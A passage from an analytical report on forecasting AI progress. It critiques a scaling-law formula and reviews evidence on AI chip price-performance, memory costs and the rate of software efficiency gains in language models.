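| 2 | 760,000 | 0.43 |

X depends only on the combined growth of efficiency and budget. It can be 0.75 if efficiency doubles every two years on a flat budget, or if the budget doubles every two years with no efficiency gains. In the second case the yearly budget ends up 32 times as large, which a growing industry might well afford.

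Efficiency gains are therefore "required" only once budgets stop growing fast enough. Lu nearly concedes this in the 2026 paper, accepting that larger clusters can provide part of the improvement and saying that progress "becomes much easier when efficiency compounds as well".

Budgets cannot keep multiplying indefinitely, so that point is likely to come. Lu's conclusion is sound for the long run, but it does not show that AI progress today would stop without efficiency gains.

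The formula also treats g and b as independent. If the effort view is right, g falls when the budget stops growing, so efficiency gains would become harder to get just when progress depends on them most.

### Which exponent?

Both papers are preprints by a single author, and neither checks the formula against the losses of real models over time. The 2025 paper lists that check as future work. Until someone does it, the results depend on whether the inputs are right, beginning with k.

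The 2025 paper applies the scaling law to the whole loss, as if it could fall to zero. Both the initial loss of 1.0 and the target of 0.68 are below the floor of 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues found, so on text like theirs, no number of GPUs or years would be enough to reach the target. A loss of 0.68 may be possible elsewhere, because floors differ between datasets and between ways of splitting text into tokens. Still, the example only illustrates the formula and should not be read as a forecast.

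The 2026 paper adds the floor but keeps a small exponent, 0.063, for which it gives no source. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) shows why this combination is doubtful. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted a formula without a floor to fairly small models, and had left the parameters that represent the vocabulary out of their count. Pearce and Song generated artificial training results from the Chinchilla formula, analysed them in the same way and obtained exponents of 0.066 to 0.069. The Chinchilla formula itself includes a floor and has an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178. Lu's 0.063 is typical of fits without a floor, so it doesn't belong in a formula for the loss above the floor.

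Halving the excess loss takes about 60,000 times the compute (16 doublings) if k is 0.063, but only about 90 times (six or seven doublings) if k is 0.155. With k = 0.155, the four values of X in the table above become 0.69, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.12, and efficiency doubling at the pace of Moore's law would halve the excess loss in ten years without any growth in budgets.

The larger exponent makes the task look easier than it is, because it describes only how fast the excess above the floor shrinks, and that excess is a small part of the total loss. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, the unrounded Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 1.92, of which only 0.23 lies above the floor. Halving the excess would lower the total by 6 percent.

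The height of the floor is uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their fit raises the floor to 1.82 and β from 0.285 to 0.366. This puts a model like Chinchilla only 0.16 above the floor instead of 0.23. The new fit also accounts for the upper end of Pearce and Song's range for k.

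### Does the exponent stay the same?

Even a correct k is useful for a ten-year forecast only if it stays the same. The best evidence that it does comes from Kaplan and colleagues, whose power law held over eight orders of magnitude in compute. But Hoffmann and colleagues found that the relation between compute and loss curves slightly, so projections from very small models differed from those based on larger ones. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025), a study of training methods, found that changing the range of compute used for the fit can change the exponents dramatically.

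Researchers are still revising the formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the results of six language models and found that leaving out the floor changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two. *Skaling* (2026) combines the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas, and in most cases the combination predicts results outside the fitted range more accurately than the Chinchilla formula does. A forecast for thousands of times more compute goes far outside that range.

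Lu argues that better engineering cannot change k, because k depends only on α and β. (The 2025 paper incorrectly gives the expression as α/(α + β), which would put k above 0.5, but its calculations use 0.048, and the 2026 paper gives the correct expression.) But α and β come from fits to particular models, data and training methods, so they can vary, and Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that future methods should try to raise them.

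Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* that efficiency gains can grow with scale. They compared optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, on models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Their new optimiser used up to 40 percent less compute than a standard one, and in its best setting the advantage grew with scale. The advantage of Muon, another recent optimiser, shrank with scale. A gain that varies with scale changes the slope of the curve, whereas Lu's formula allows only for gains that reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. The models were small, so it is unclear whether the new optimiser's advantage would keep growing.

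### Loss and capability

Lu's formula predicts loss, but people who forecast AI usually want to know what systems will be able to do. Lu acknowledges in the 2026 paper that the scaling law does not match an amount of compute to any universal level of capability.

Chinchilla shows how loosely loss and benchmark accuracy are connected. Hoffmann and colleagues trained it with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, which was itself an efficiency gain. Chinchilla's loss on a collection of web pages was 3.5 percent lower than Gopher's. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, was more than 7 percentage points higher, at 67.5 percent. The change varied by subject, with accuracy rising from 66 to 73 percent in astronomy but falling from 37 to 32 percent in college mathematics.

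A small reduction in loss can therefore accompany a useful improvement. Since the formula has no term for capability, we can't tell from an X of 0.86 after ten years whether capabilities have barely moved.

Developers also improve models after this first stage of training, through reinforcement learning and by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Lu expects similar laws to apply to these methods but says that researchers have not agreed on their form. Without an agreed law, nobody can calculate how many efficiency doublings those improvements need.

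### Doubling rates that measure different things

Lu calculates the remaining input, g, by dividing log₂ R by the number of years it took to improve by a factor of R. The result depends on what R measures.

Lu bases one estimate on image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known early model, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019 (g = 0.75). Another uses the price of running language models, where the cost of answering questions as well as GPT-3.5 fell by a factor of 280 in two years (g = 4.1). The 2025 paper also cites Nvidia's claim that the energy efficiency of its hardware for running AI models rose 45,000-fold in eight years, or about two doublings a year.

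None of these figures measures g in the formula, the logical compute that a training budget buys. The first covers software but not chips, and it is for a fixed target in vision. The second is about the price of running a finished model, which can fall because a smaller model now does the same job or because sellers accept lower profits. The third is also about running models, and it comes from a company that sells the hardware.

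Lu says the rates of 0.75 and 4.1 are "not directly comparable", but presents them as evidence that efficiency has been improving at least as fast as under Moore's law. That may be true, but the range is too wide for a forecast. With k = 0.063 and a flat budget, a g of 0.75 leaves 69 percent of the excess loss after ten years, while a g of 4.1 leaves 18 percent. To narrow the range, a forecaster needs separate measurements of how fast training hardware and training software improve.

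## How fast are AI chips improving, and why?

At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 2.5 times as much performance as at the start of 2023. Epoch AI calculated this from the sales and prices of 24 chips, and fitted a growth rate of 49 percent a year after inflation, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, corresponds to 41 percent a year. The margin of error on Epoch AI's figure runs from 36 to 66 percent, so performance per dollar may have grown no faster than Moore's law.

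### Rates and doubling times

Performance here means the peak speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet, adjusted for the length of the numbers the chip works with. A chip can process roughly twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones. Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so switching to shorter numbers does not by itself raise the performance figure.

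Performance per dollar grew unevenly. From early 2023 to mid-2024 it rose only 6 percent a year, while most of the money went on the H100, which Nvidia had released in 2022. It then grew at close to 100 percent a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. Because the data include only one large change of product, the fitted growth rate depends heavily on the method. Using only the first and last quarters would give 40 percent a year.

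Over a longer period the pace has been slower. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32 percent a year. Comparing two well-chosen chips can make progress look much faster. The H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's 2016 P100, which would mean a doubling every 1.5 years.

Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* reports that the energy efficiency of leading chips, measured in operations per joule, has improved by about 40 percent a year. That is a doubling every 2.1 years. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips also gives 40 percent, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would correspond to 29 percent a year. In the overview's own example, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020. That is a doubling every 2.5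 years, between the other two figures.

A chip's memory is measured by its capacity (how much data it holds) and its bandwidth (how fast the chip can read that data). The A100 has 80 gigabytes and reads 2 terabytes a second, according to GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*. The B200 reads 8 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and *HBM content per AI accelerator* lists 288 gigabytes for its successor, the B300. These are one company's best chips, and improvement across the wider record is slower. A Stanford course page, using Epoch AI's estimates, puts memory bandwidth growth at 28 percent a year. *Latest Trends in Machine Learning Hardware Performance* (Adrian, 2025) summarises older data in which capacity and bandwidth each took about four years to double.

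| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, components per chip | from 1975 | 41% | 2 years |
| Price-performance, chips sold | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Price-performance, across chip generations | since the early 2010s | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Energy efficiency, leading chips | long-run trend | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Memory bandwidth, A100 to B200 | 2020–2024 | 41% | 2 years |
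| Memory capacity, A100 to B300 | 2020–2025 | 29% | 2.7 years |

Memory matters most when a finished model is answering questions. For each token, the chip has to read every parameter in use, and it does very little arithmetic with each one. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* estimates that a chip serving few users at once does one or two operations per byte, although it could do two or three hundred in the time it takes to read that byte. Nvidia's H200, for example, does arithmetic no faster than the H100 but has 76 percent more memory and 43 percent more memory bandwidth, and Nvidia reported that it ran one of Meta's Llama models up to 1.9 times as fast.

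Operations per dollar can therefore understate progress in running models. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity of newer hardware to run AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Operations per second remain the better guide for training, which processes many tokens at once and so does more arithmetic per byte of data moved.

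### More chips or better chips?

Developers also buy more chips every year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of more chips from that of faster chips. It covers about 500 systems and fits trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. Between 2019 and early 2025, the performance of these systems at 16-bit precision grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips per system and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year.

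About two thirds of the growth in the performance of leading AI systems came from higher spending, and the rest came from better performance per dollar. The cost of the hardware in a leading system grew 1.9-fold a year, while performance per dollar grew 1.36-fold. In doublings per year, spending contributed 0.94 and performance per dollar 0.44. Splitting the growth evenly between more chips and better chips overstates the contribution of hardware progress, because the better chips also cost more. With flat budgets, performance would have grown 36 percent a year instead of about 150 percent, assuming chips would have improved just as fast without the extra sales.

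The fastest system in 2019 was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with about 28,000 chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000. Colossus had seven times as many chips and was over 50 times as fast. But it cost about $7 billion, 35 times as much as Summit, so performance per dollar rose only about 50% in six years. Two machines are a poor basis for a trend, though, because Oak Ridge reportedly bought its chips at close to half price, and Pilz and colleagues' cost estimates can be wrong by a factor of three.

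Pilz and colleagues describe a loop in which investment paid for better systems, which attracted users and more investment. This fits the weak claim, in which effort responds to rewards. But the data come from a boom, so they can't show what happens to chips when investors lose interest.

### Where Nvidia's gains came from

Nvidia's chips provided about two thirds of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. The company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has given the best-known explanation of why they improved. His slides, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), show an increase from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X in 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. Dally calls this thousandfold gain in ten years "Huang's law", after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The slides attribute the gain to four sources, including sparsity, which contributed a factor of 2 according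 to WhatPSU's *The Chief Scientist of NVIDIA restates Huang's Law*.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Room for more |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 8 | 16 | Little below 4 bits |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | Less with each step |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 nanometres to 5 | 2.5 | Some, at rising cost |
| Sparsity | 2 | Depends on the models |

The four factors multiply to 1,000. Shorter numbers help because the circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so using a quarter of the bits can shrink it to a sixteenth of its size. Complex instructions help because a chip uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction, and a single instruction that multiplies two small tables of numbers performs many operations. Once this overhead is a small part of the total energy, complex instructions can save little more. Sparsity means skipping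 multiplications by zero, which works if developers can set half of a model's parameters to zero in a pattern that the chip supports.

The split depends partly on how each source of improvement is counted. The Next Platform counts the move to 8 bits as a factor of 4, since the numbers are a quarter as long, and leaves a factor of 100 for chip design. The choice affects forecasts. Without shorter numbers and sparsity, Dally's figures leave a 31-fold gain in ten years, or a doubling every two years, as in Moore's law. If shorter numbers count as only a factor of 4, the remaining gain is 125-fold, or a doubling every 1.4 years.

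Outside estimates that hold the number format fixed are closer to the lower figure. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman finds that 16-bit performance grew 36 percent a year, or 22-fold in a decade. Rahman also finds further gains from shorter numbers and from circuits designed for multiplying tables of numbers, and attributes the improvement to rising transistor counts, better manufacturing and specialised design. Dally's factor of 2.5 for manufacturing probably understates its role, because denser chips also make room for specialised circuits. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises Huang's law for mixing number formats, which it estimates nearly doubles the apparent progress.

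Nvidia has since updated its claim to a 5,000-fold gain in 12 years, with the B200 at 20,000 trillion operations per second, according to slides published by the National Academies. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a lecture in Singapore, Dally attributed the gain mostly to number formats, instructions, sparsity and packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one chip. The B200 is five times as fast as the H100 by Nvidia's count. Using two large pieces of silicon instead of one accounts for a factor of about 2, and support for 4-bit numbers accounts for another 2, which leaves a factor of about 1.25 for everything else.

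Performance per chip is a poor measure of efficiency because a second piece of silicon costs money and uses power. The same slides give a 1,250-fold improvement in energy efficiency, a quarter of the gain in performance, so a chip now draws about four times as much power.

### How much room is left?

Developers can shorten numbers only so far. Going from 4 bits to 1 would take two more halvings and make chips about four times as fast if models still worked, but Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below 4. In Pilz and colleagues' data, performance per dollar grew 1.51-fold a year when they counted each system at its fastest number format, and 1.36-fold at 16 bits. The difference gives an idea of how much shorter formats have contributed. If formats stop getting shorter and nothing replaces that gain, performance per dollar would double every 2.3 years instead of every 1.7.

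Thermodynamics would allow far more improvement than this. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The H100 does about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or some 250 million times the minimum for a single bit. But an operation involves many bits, transistors need much more than the minimum energy to switch reliably, and moving data along wires takes energy too. The practical limit of silicon chips must therefore be much closer, though we can't work out how close from this calculation.

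Test chips are a better guide to the next few years. According to Nvidia's *Wide Horizons*, Dally described one that ran a language model at nearly 100 trillion operations per second per watt. The Next Platform puts the H100's generation at about 10 trillion. At 40 percent a year, a tenfold improvement takes about seven years, which suggests that the trend in energy efficiency could last until about 2029, counting from the H100's release in 2022. But this is a vendor's laboratory result, and part of the chip's efficiency comes from techniques for using shorter numbers, the source of gains closest to running out.

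Engineers may also have made the easier gains first. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports Dally's view that every new processor now requires fresh inventions, whereas engineers a generation ago could essentially rely on transistors getting smaller. This fits the view that progress depends on effort, although shrinking transistors also required a growing number of researchers.

### Better chips without cheaper computing

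Forecasting price-performance means predicting prices as well as engineering progress, and shortages can push prices up even while chips improve. The clearest recent case is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it. Epoch AI reports that AI chips used over 90 percent of the HBM produced in 2025, and that prices jumped in early 2026 because demand still outgrew supply.

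High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the largest component cost of an AI chip. Its share of component spending rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025, according to *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026). The processor accounts for only about 13 percent. If a better manufacturing process halved the processor's cost, it would save about 6.5 percent of the total, and a rise of about 10 percent in the price of HBM would cancel that saving.

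How much of this reaches buyers depends on the chip designers. The four largest designers for which Epoch AI tracks costs spent about $32 billion on HBM in 2025, out of roughly $53 billion on all components. Buyers paid about $196 billion for AI chips. If the price of HBM doubled and designers passed on only the extra cost, chips would become about 16 percent more expensive, and a 49 percent gain in price-performance would shrink to 28 percent for that year. If designers instead raised prices by the same percentage as their costs, 60 percent, buyers would get less for their money than the year before. Nvidia's high margins leave it room to absorb some of the increase, but in a shortage it has little reason to.

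Epoch AI's 49 percent figure would not reflect any of this. The series ends in 2025, before the jump in memory prices. It also uses one fixed price for each chip except the H100, so the estimate stays the same if a buyer pays more for one of those chips a year later. The H100's assumed price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Rental prices would respond sooner, because owners can charge more for machines they already have.

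Government policy can also hold back price-performance. In the third quarter of 2024, about a tenth of the spending in Epoch AI's data went to the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. It offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. The rules kept Nvidia from selling those customers the better chips it could already build.

The industry has kept making more chips despite higher memory prices. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom doubled the total computing power of the TPUs (Google's AI chips) it shipped, by shipping 65 percent more chips and shifting to faster ones.

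Electricity also limits how many chips a company can run, whatever the chips cost. Energy efficiency and price-performance have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of chips needs about as much power as before, and power demand grows in line with spending. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading systems doubled every year, and they expect power to be the main obstacle to further growth. If that doubling continued, the largest system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce.

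Others at Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter, listed in *AI energy use*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. So far, growth at the largest sites has supported this. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months, faster than in Pilz and colleagues' data.

If power did run short, further growth would depend on energy efficiency. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the computation leading systems do per watt grows by 34% a year, and they attribute almost all of this to better chips. But for most systems they calculated power by multiplying the chips' rated power by a fixed allowance for other equipment, so gains from other sources would barely show up. At a site with a fixed power supply, performance could then grow by about a third a year instead of 2.5-fold.

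## How fast is AI software becoming more efficient?

According to most estimates, software efficiency is growing much faster than the price-performance of chips, often three- to tenfold a year. These estimates are far less certain than those for chips, because chip speeds are easy to look up, while researchers have to infer software efficiency from AI models whose developers often keep the training compute secret.

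### Two ways to estimate the rate

One way to measure efficiency gains in AI software is to choose a test score and track, year by year, the least training compute a model needed to reach it. The other is to fit a formula that relates capability to compute and release date, and attribute whatever compute doesn't explain to better software.

Suppose that in January 2024 a model trained with 10²⁵ operations scores 50 on some test. A year later, one company's model scores 50 with 10²⁴ operations and another's scores 65 with 10²⁶. Under the first method, we compare the two models that scored 50, which gives a tenfold gain in efficiency.

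The second method's result depends heavily on how many points extra compute adds by itself. If tenfold compute adds 10 points, the methods of 2024 would have scored 60 with 10²⁶ operations, so better software added only 5 points. That is half the effect of a tenfold increase in compute, which on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 3.2 (√10). But if tenfold compute adds only 7.5 points, the old methods would have scored 57.5, so better software also added 7.5 points and the software gain is tenfold after all.

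### Estimates since 2012

Hernandez and Brown (2020), then at OpenAI, used the first method on image recognition and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. This is the source of Lu's 16-month halving time. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* fits a formula to about a hundred vision models. It estimates that better algorithms were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months.

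The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They added two efficiency factors to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/(q_N × N)^α + B/(q_D × D)^β

If q_D is 2, a model learns as much from one token as it used to learn from two, and q_N is the equivalent factor for parameters. With both factors growing exponentially with the calendar year, the compute needed for a given loss fell about threefold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 as 22,000-fold, which is 2.5-fold a year over 11 years. A threefold yearly gain would have produced a total of 177,000-fold, because small differences in the yearly rate compound.

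This formula builds in the trend view by making efficiency depend only on the date. If larger research budgets or larger training runs caused part of the gain, the fit still counts that part as an effect of time.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

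capability = slope × ln(training compute) + software quality

To keep software gains out of the slope, they measured it within families of models that share a training recipe and differ in compute. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models, software quality rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

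e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The Llama 2 slope alone would give a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 slope a factor of 20. Twelve models from one company therefore determine much of the answer.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the first method to models from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the lowest training compute used so far to reach each level of an index of benchmark scores. The median fall across levels is 16-fold per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement is nearly 60-fold.

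Only a handful of models determine the trend at each level, which can produce absurd results. Epoch AI notes that one level gives a rate of 30,000-fold a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the training compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) gives a much lower estimate, based on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 until it reaches a fixed loss, using the same data and eight H100 chips. Gundlach estimates that efficiency at this scale grew 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.2-fold with better data. Entrants saved almost all of their time by doing fewer operations rather than by keeping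 the chips busier. Some of their techniques may work only on small models, so this is weak evidence about the largest ones.

Few of these estimates fully capture post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after it has learned to predict text. Developers publish little about how much compute this stage takes. Anson Ho, the lead author of both fitted estimates for language models, allowed for post-training in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI and guessed that software efficiency grows about tenfold a year. As one check on how fast progress has been, he compared GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used the same training compute but does much better on MMLU. That implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

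| Estimate | Period | Data | Growth per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 2012–2019 | Compute to match AlexNet | ×1.7 | One target, in vision |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Loss of language models | ×3 | ×1.5 to ×64 (95% interval, updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most capable models | Up to 2025 | Benchmark scores and compute | ×6 | ×1 to ×50 |
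| Ho and colleagues, 2025, models with the best software | Up to 2025 | Benchmark scores and compute | ×9 | ×3 to ×40 |
| MIRI, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Least compute to reach a score | ×16 to ×60 | ×2 to ×200 (80% interval around an overall guess of ×20) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Recent years | Judgement, including post-training | ×10 | ×2 to ×50 (80% interval) |
| Gundlach, 2026 | 2019–2026 | Training contest, small models | ×1.6 | ×2.2 with better data |

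### Catching up and moving the frontier

Some of this spread exists because the estimates measure different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing system. Frontier progress is the improvement in the most capable systems that comes from better software, for a given amount of compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure because researchers need to know how older methods would have performed with today's compute. For example, nobody trained a model with ten times GPT-4's compute using only the techniques of 2023.

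Companies that are catching up can learn from the systems they are trying to match through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capability of Google's BERT with 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT. That is a saving of more than 30-fold, but it leaves out the compute needed to train BERT in the first place. Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability but doesn't let a developer go beyond the best existing model with the same compute. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models for this reason, while MIRI's estimate includes them.

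The accounting identity for effective compute requires the frontier rate of software progress. If a forecaster instead used a catch-up rate of 60, with spending growing fourfold a year and price-performance 1.25-fold, effective compute at the frontier would grow 300-fold a year. Catch-up rates are useful for forecasting how soon smaller companies will be able to train what only the largest can train today.

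### Whitfill's objection

Compute and software quality have both risen over the years, so it is hard to separate their effects statistically. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, adds that software quality also differs between developers in the same year, and that developers choose how much compute and data to use partly based on that quality.

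Suppose two companies release equally good models in the same year, but one has better software and the other makes up for it with ten times as much data. In a fit that treats their software as equal, the extra data appears to have made no difference. The fit then attributes too little of the progress over the years to data and too much to software, so the estimated rate of software progress is too high. If instead the companies with the best software also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the software's effect to data, and the estimate is too low.

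The bias can therefore make estimates too high or too low. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year was estimated at 93 percent when better software was paired with less data (a correlation of −0.5), and at 16.5 percent when it was paired with more data (a correlation of +0.5). The exact figures depend on how much variation in software quality the simulations assume.

Whitfill offers one piece of evidence that the published rate is too high. Controlled experiments that keep the software fixed find an exponent β for data of about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04 from models released over the years. The growth rate of data efficiency is the estimated effect of time divided by β, so an exponent about nine times too small makes that rate about nine times too high.

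This correction applies to the continuous growth rate, not to the yearly factor. A threefold yearly gain is a continuous rate of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. A ninth of that is about 0.12, or 13 percent a year, which would mean that software improves more slowly than chips.

Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data. A rate of 13 percent a year also fits poorly with gpt-oss-20b, because five years of progress at that rate would have made it less than twice as efficient as GPT-3. In the training contest, where everyone trains on the same data, progress was faster than 13 percent a year but well below threefold. Another estimate from 2025, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, is also threefold a year, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 40. Whitfill's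 objection is a good reason to distrust any precise figure, but it is not enough to conclude that progress has been slow.

### The price of a fixed capability

Companies publish what they charge for using their models, so researchers can use prices to track efficiency when data on training compute is missing. But prices measure the cost of running a finished model rather than training it.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run models on benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the price per token, to account for models that are cheap per token but write long answers. Among the models with the best combination of score and price, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the price fell 31-fold for the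 highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins also bring prices down. If a price falls sixfold while hardware prices and the ratio of price to cost each fall by a factor of 1.4, software accounts for only about a threefold drop (6 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.4). To limit the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same model, so its price should stay close to cost. After they also divided by the fall in hardware prices, the remaining gain was about threefold a year.

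*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists this result beside two others. As halving times, the three are eight months from Epoch AI, six months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and seven and a half months from the price data. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI's figure is about training models to a given loss, while the price data is about running them.

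Prices have fallen more slowly in recent data. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a given capability fell about 40 percent a year, or by a factor of 1.7, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. The whole decline came in 2025. It happened because new, more capable models arrived at similar prices, while the prices of individual models hardly changed.

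Zhu's figure covers the whole market, whereas Gundlach and colleagues followed the best deals. But even the lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell only 37 percent a year, so this difference in method may not explain the whole gap. The two studies also cover different periods and measure capability differently.

Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task. The test is weak because it applies token counts measured in mid-2026 to every earlier month and covers only 14 of the 87 lowest-cost models in Emberson and Roodman's (2026) data. Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

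Zhu also found signs that training data may have included questions from six of the benchmarks that the capability scale depends on. Leaving out these six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models, but in two of three versions of the analysis it cut the estimated rate of price decline by more than half. This matters for the estimate by Ho and colleagues too, because their estimate also depends on the distances between models on a scale built from benchmarks.

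### The split between compute and software

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tried to separate the two contributions by measuring people's work instead of benchmark scores. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed professional tasks with one of 13 language models or with none. Tasks took about 8 percent less time for each year later that a model was released.

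Merali attributes 56 percent of this improvement to compute and 44 percent to algorithms. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6 percent less time, and compute grew about sixfold a year. Compute growth therefore accounts for 4.8 of the 8.3 percentage points before rounding, and Merali counts the remaining 3.5 points as algorithmic progress. These figures give a split of 58 to 42 rather than 56 to 44, and the paper's discussion section uses 58 to 42.

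The split between compute and algorithms is much less certain than it looks. The estimated effect of compute is too imprecise to distinguish from zero (p ≈ 0.31). It also comes from comparing models that differ in age as well as compute, so some of the effect attributed to compute may be due to better software. The share attributed to algorithms is whatever remains, which includes any improvement in how people use the models.

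Taken at face value, the 3.5 points are equivalent to a 3.8-fold increase in compute each year (0.58 orders of magnitude) from software alone, similar to the threefold estimates. Software also accounts for about half the progress on the scale that Ho and colleagues built. The most capable models gained 0.55 units a year on it, and better software alone would have added about 0.3. Software's contribution might shrink if compute stopped growing, because some techniques save more in larger training runs.

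## Where do the software gains come from?

If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would grow a million-fold in six years. Almost six years separate OpenAI's GPT-2 from DeepSeek's V3, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho doubts that changes in design alone could explain a gain that large. He suggests that developers now train on much better data, and that a few older inventions save more compute as training runs get larger. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because improving data takes continued work, while an invention that saves more at larger scale adds savings only if training runs keep growing.

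### Replacing one component at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT looked for the inventions behind the estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. For each invention, they measured the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result.

Researchers took a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, a small version of the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and swapped individual components for older versions. In these tests, most of the changes developers have made since the Transformer appeared in 2017 saved little compute. A newer way of encoding each token's position in the text cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the model's internal numbers in a stable range.

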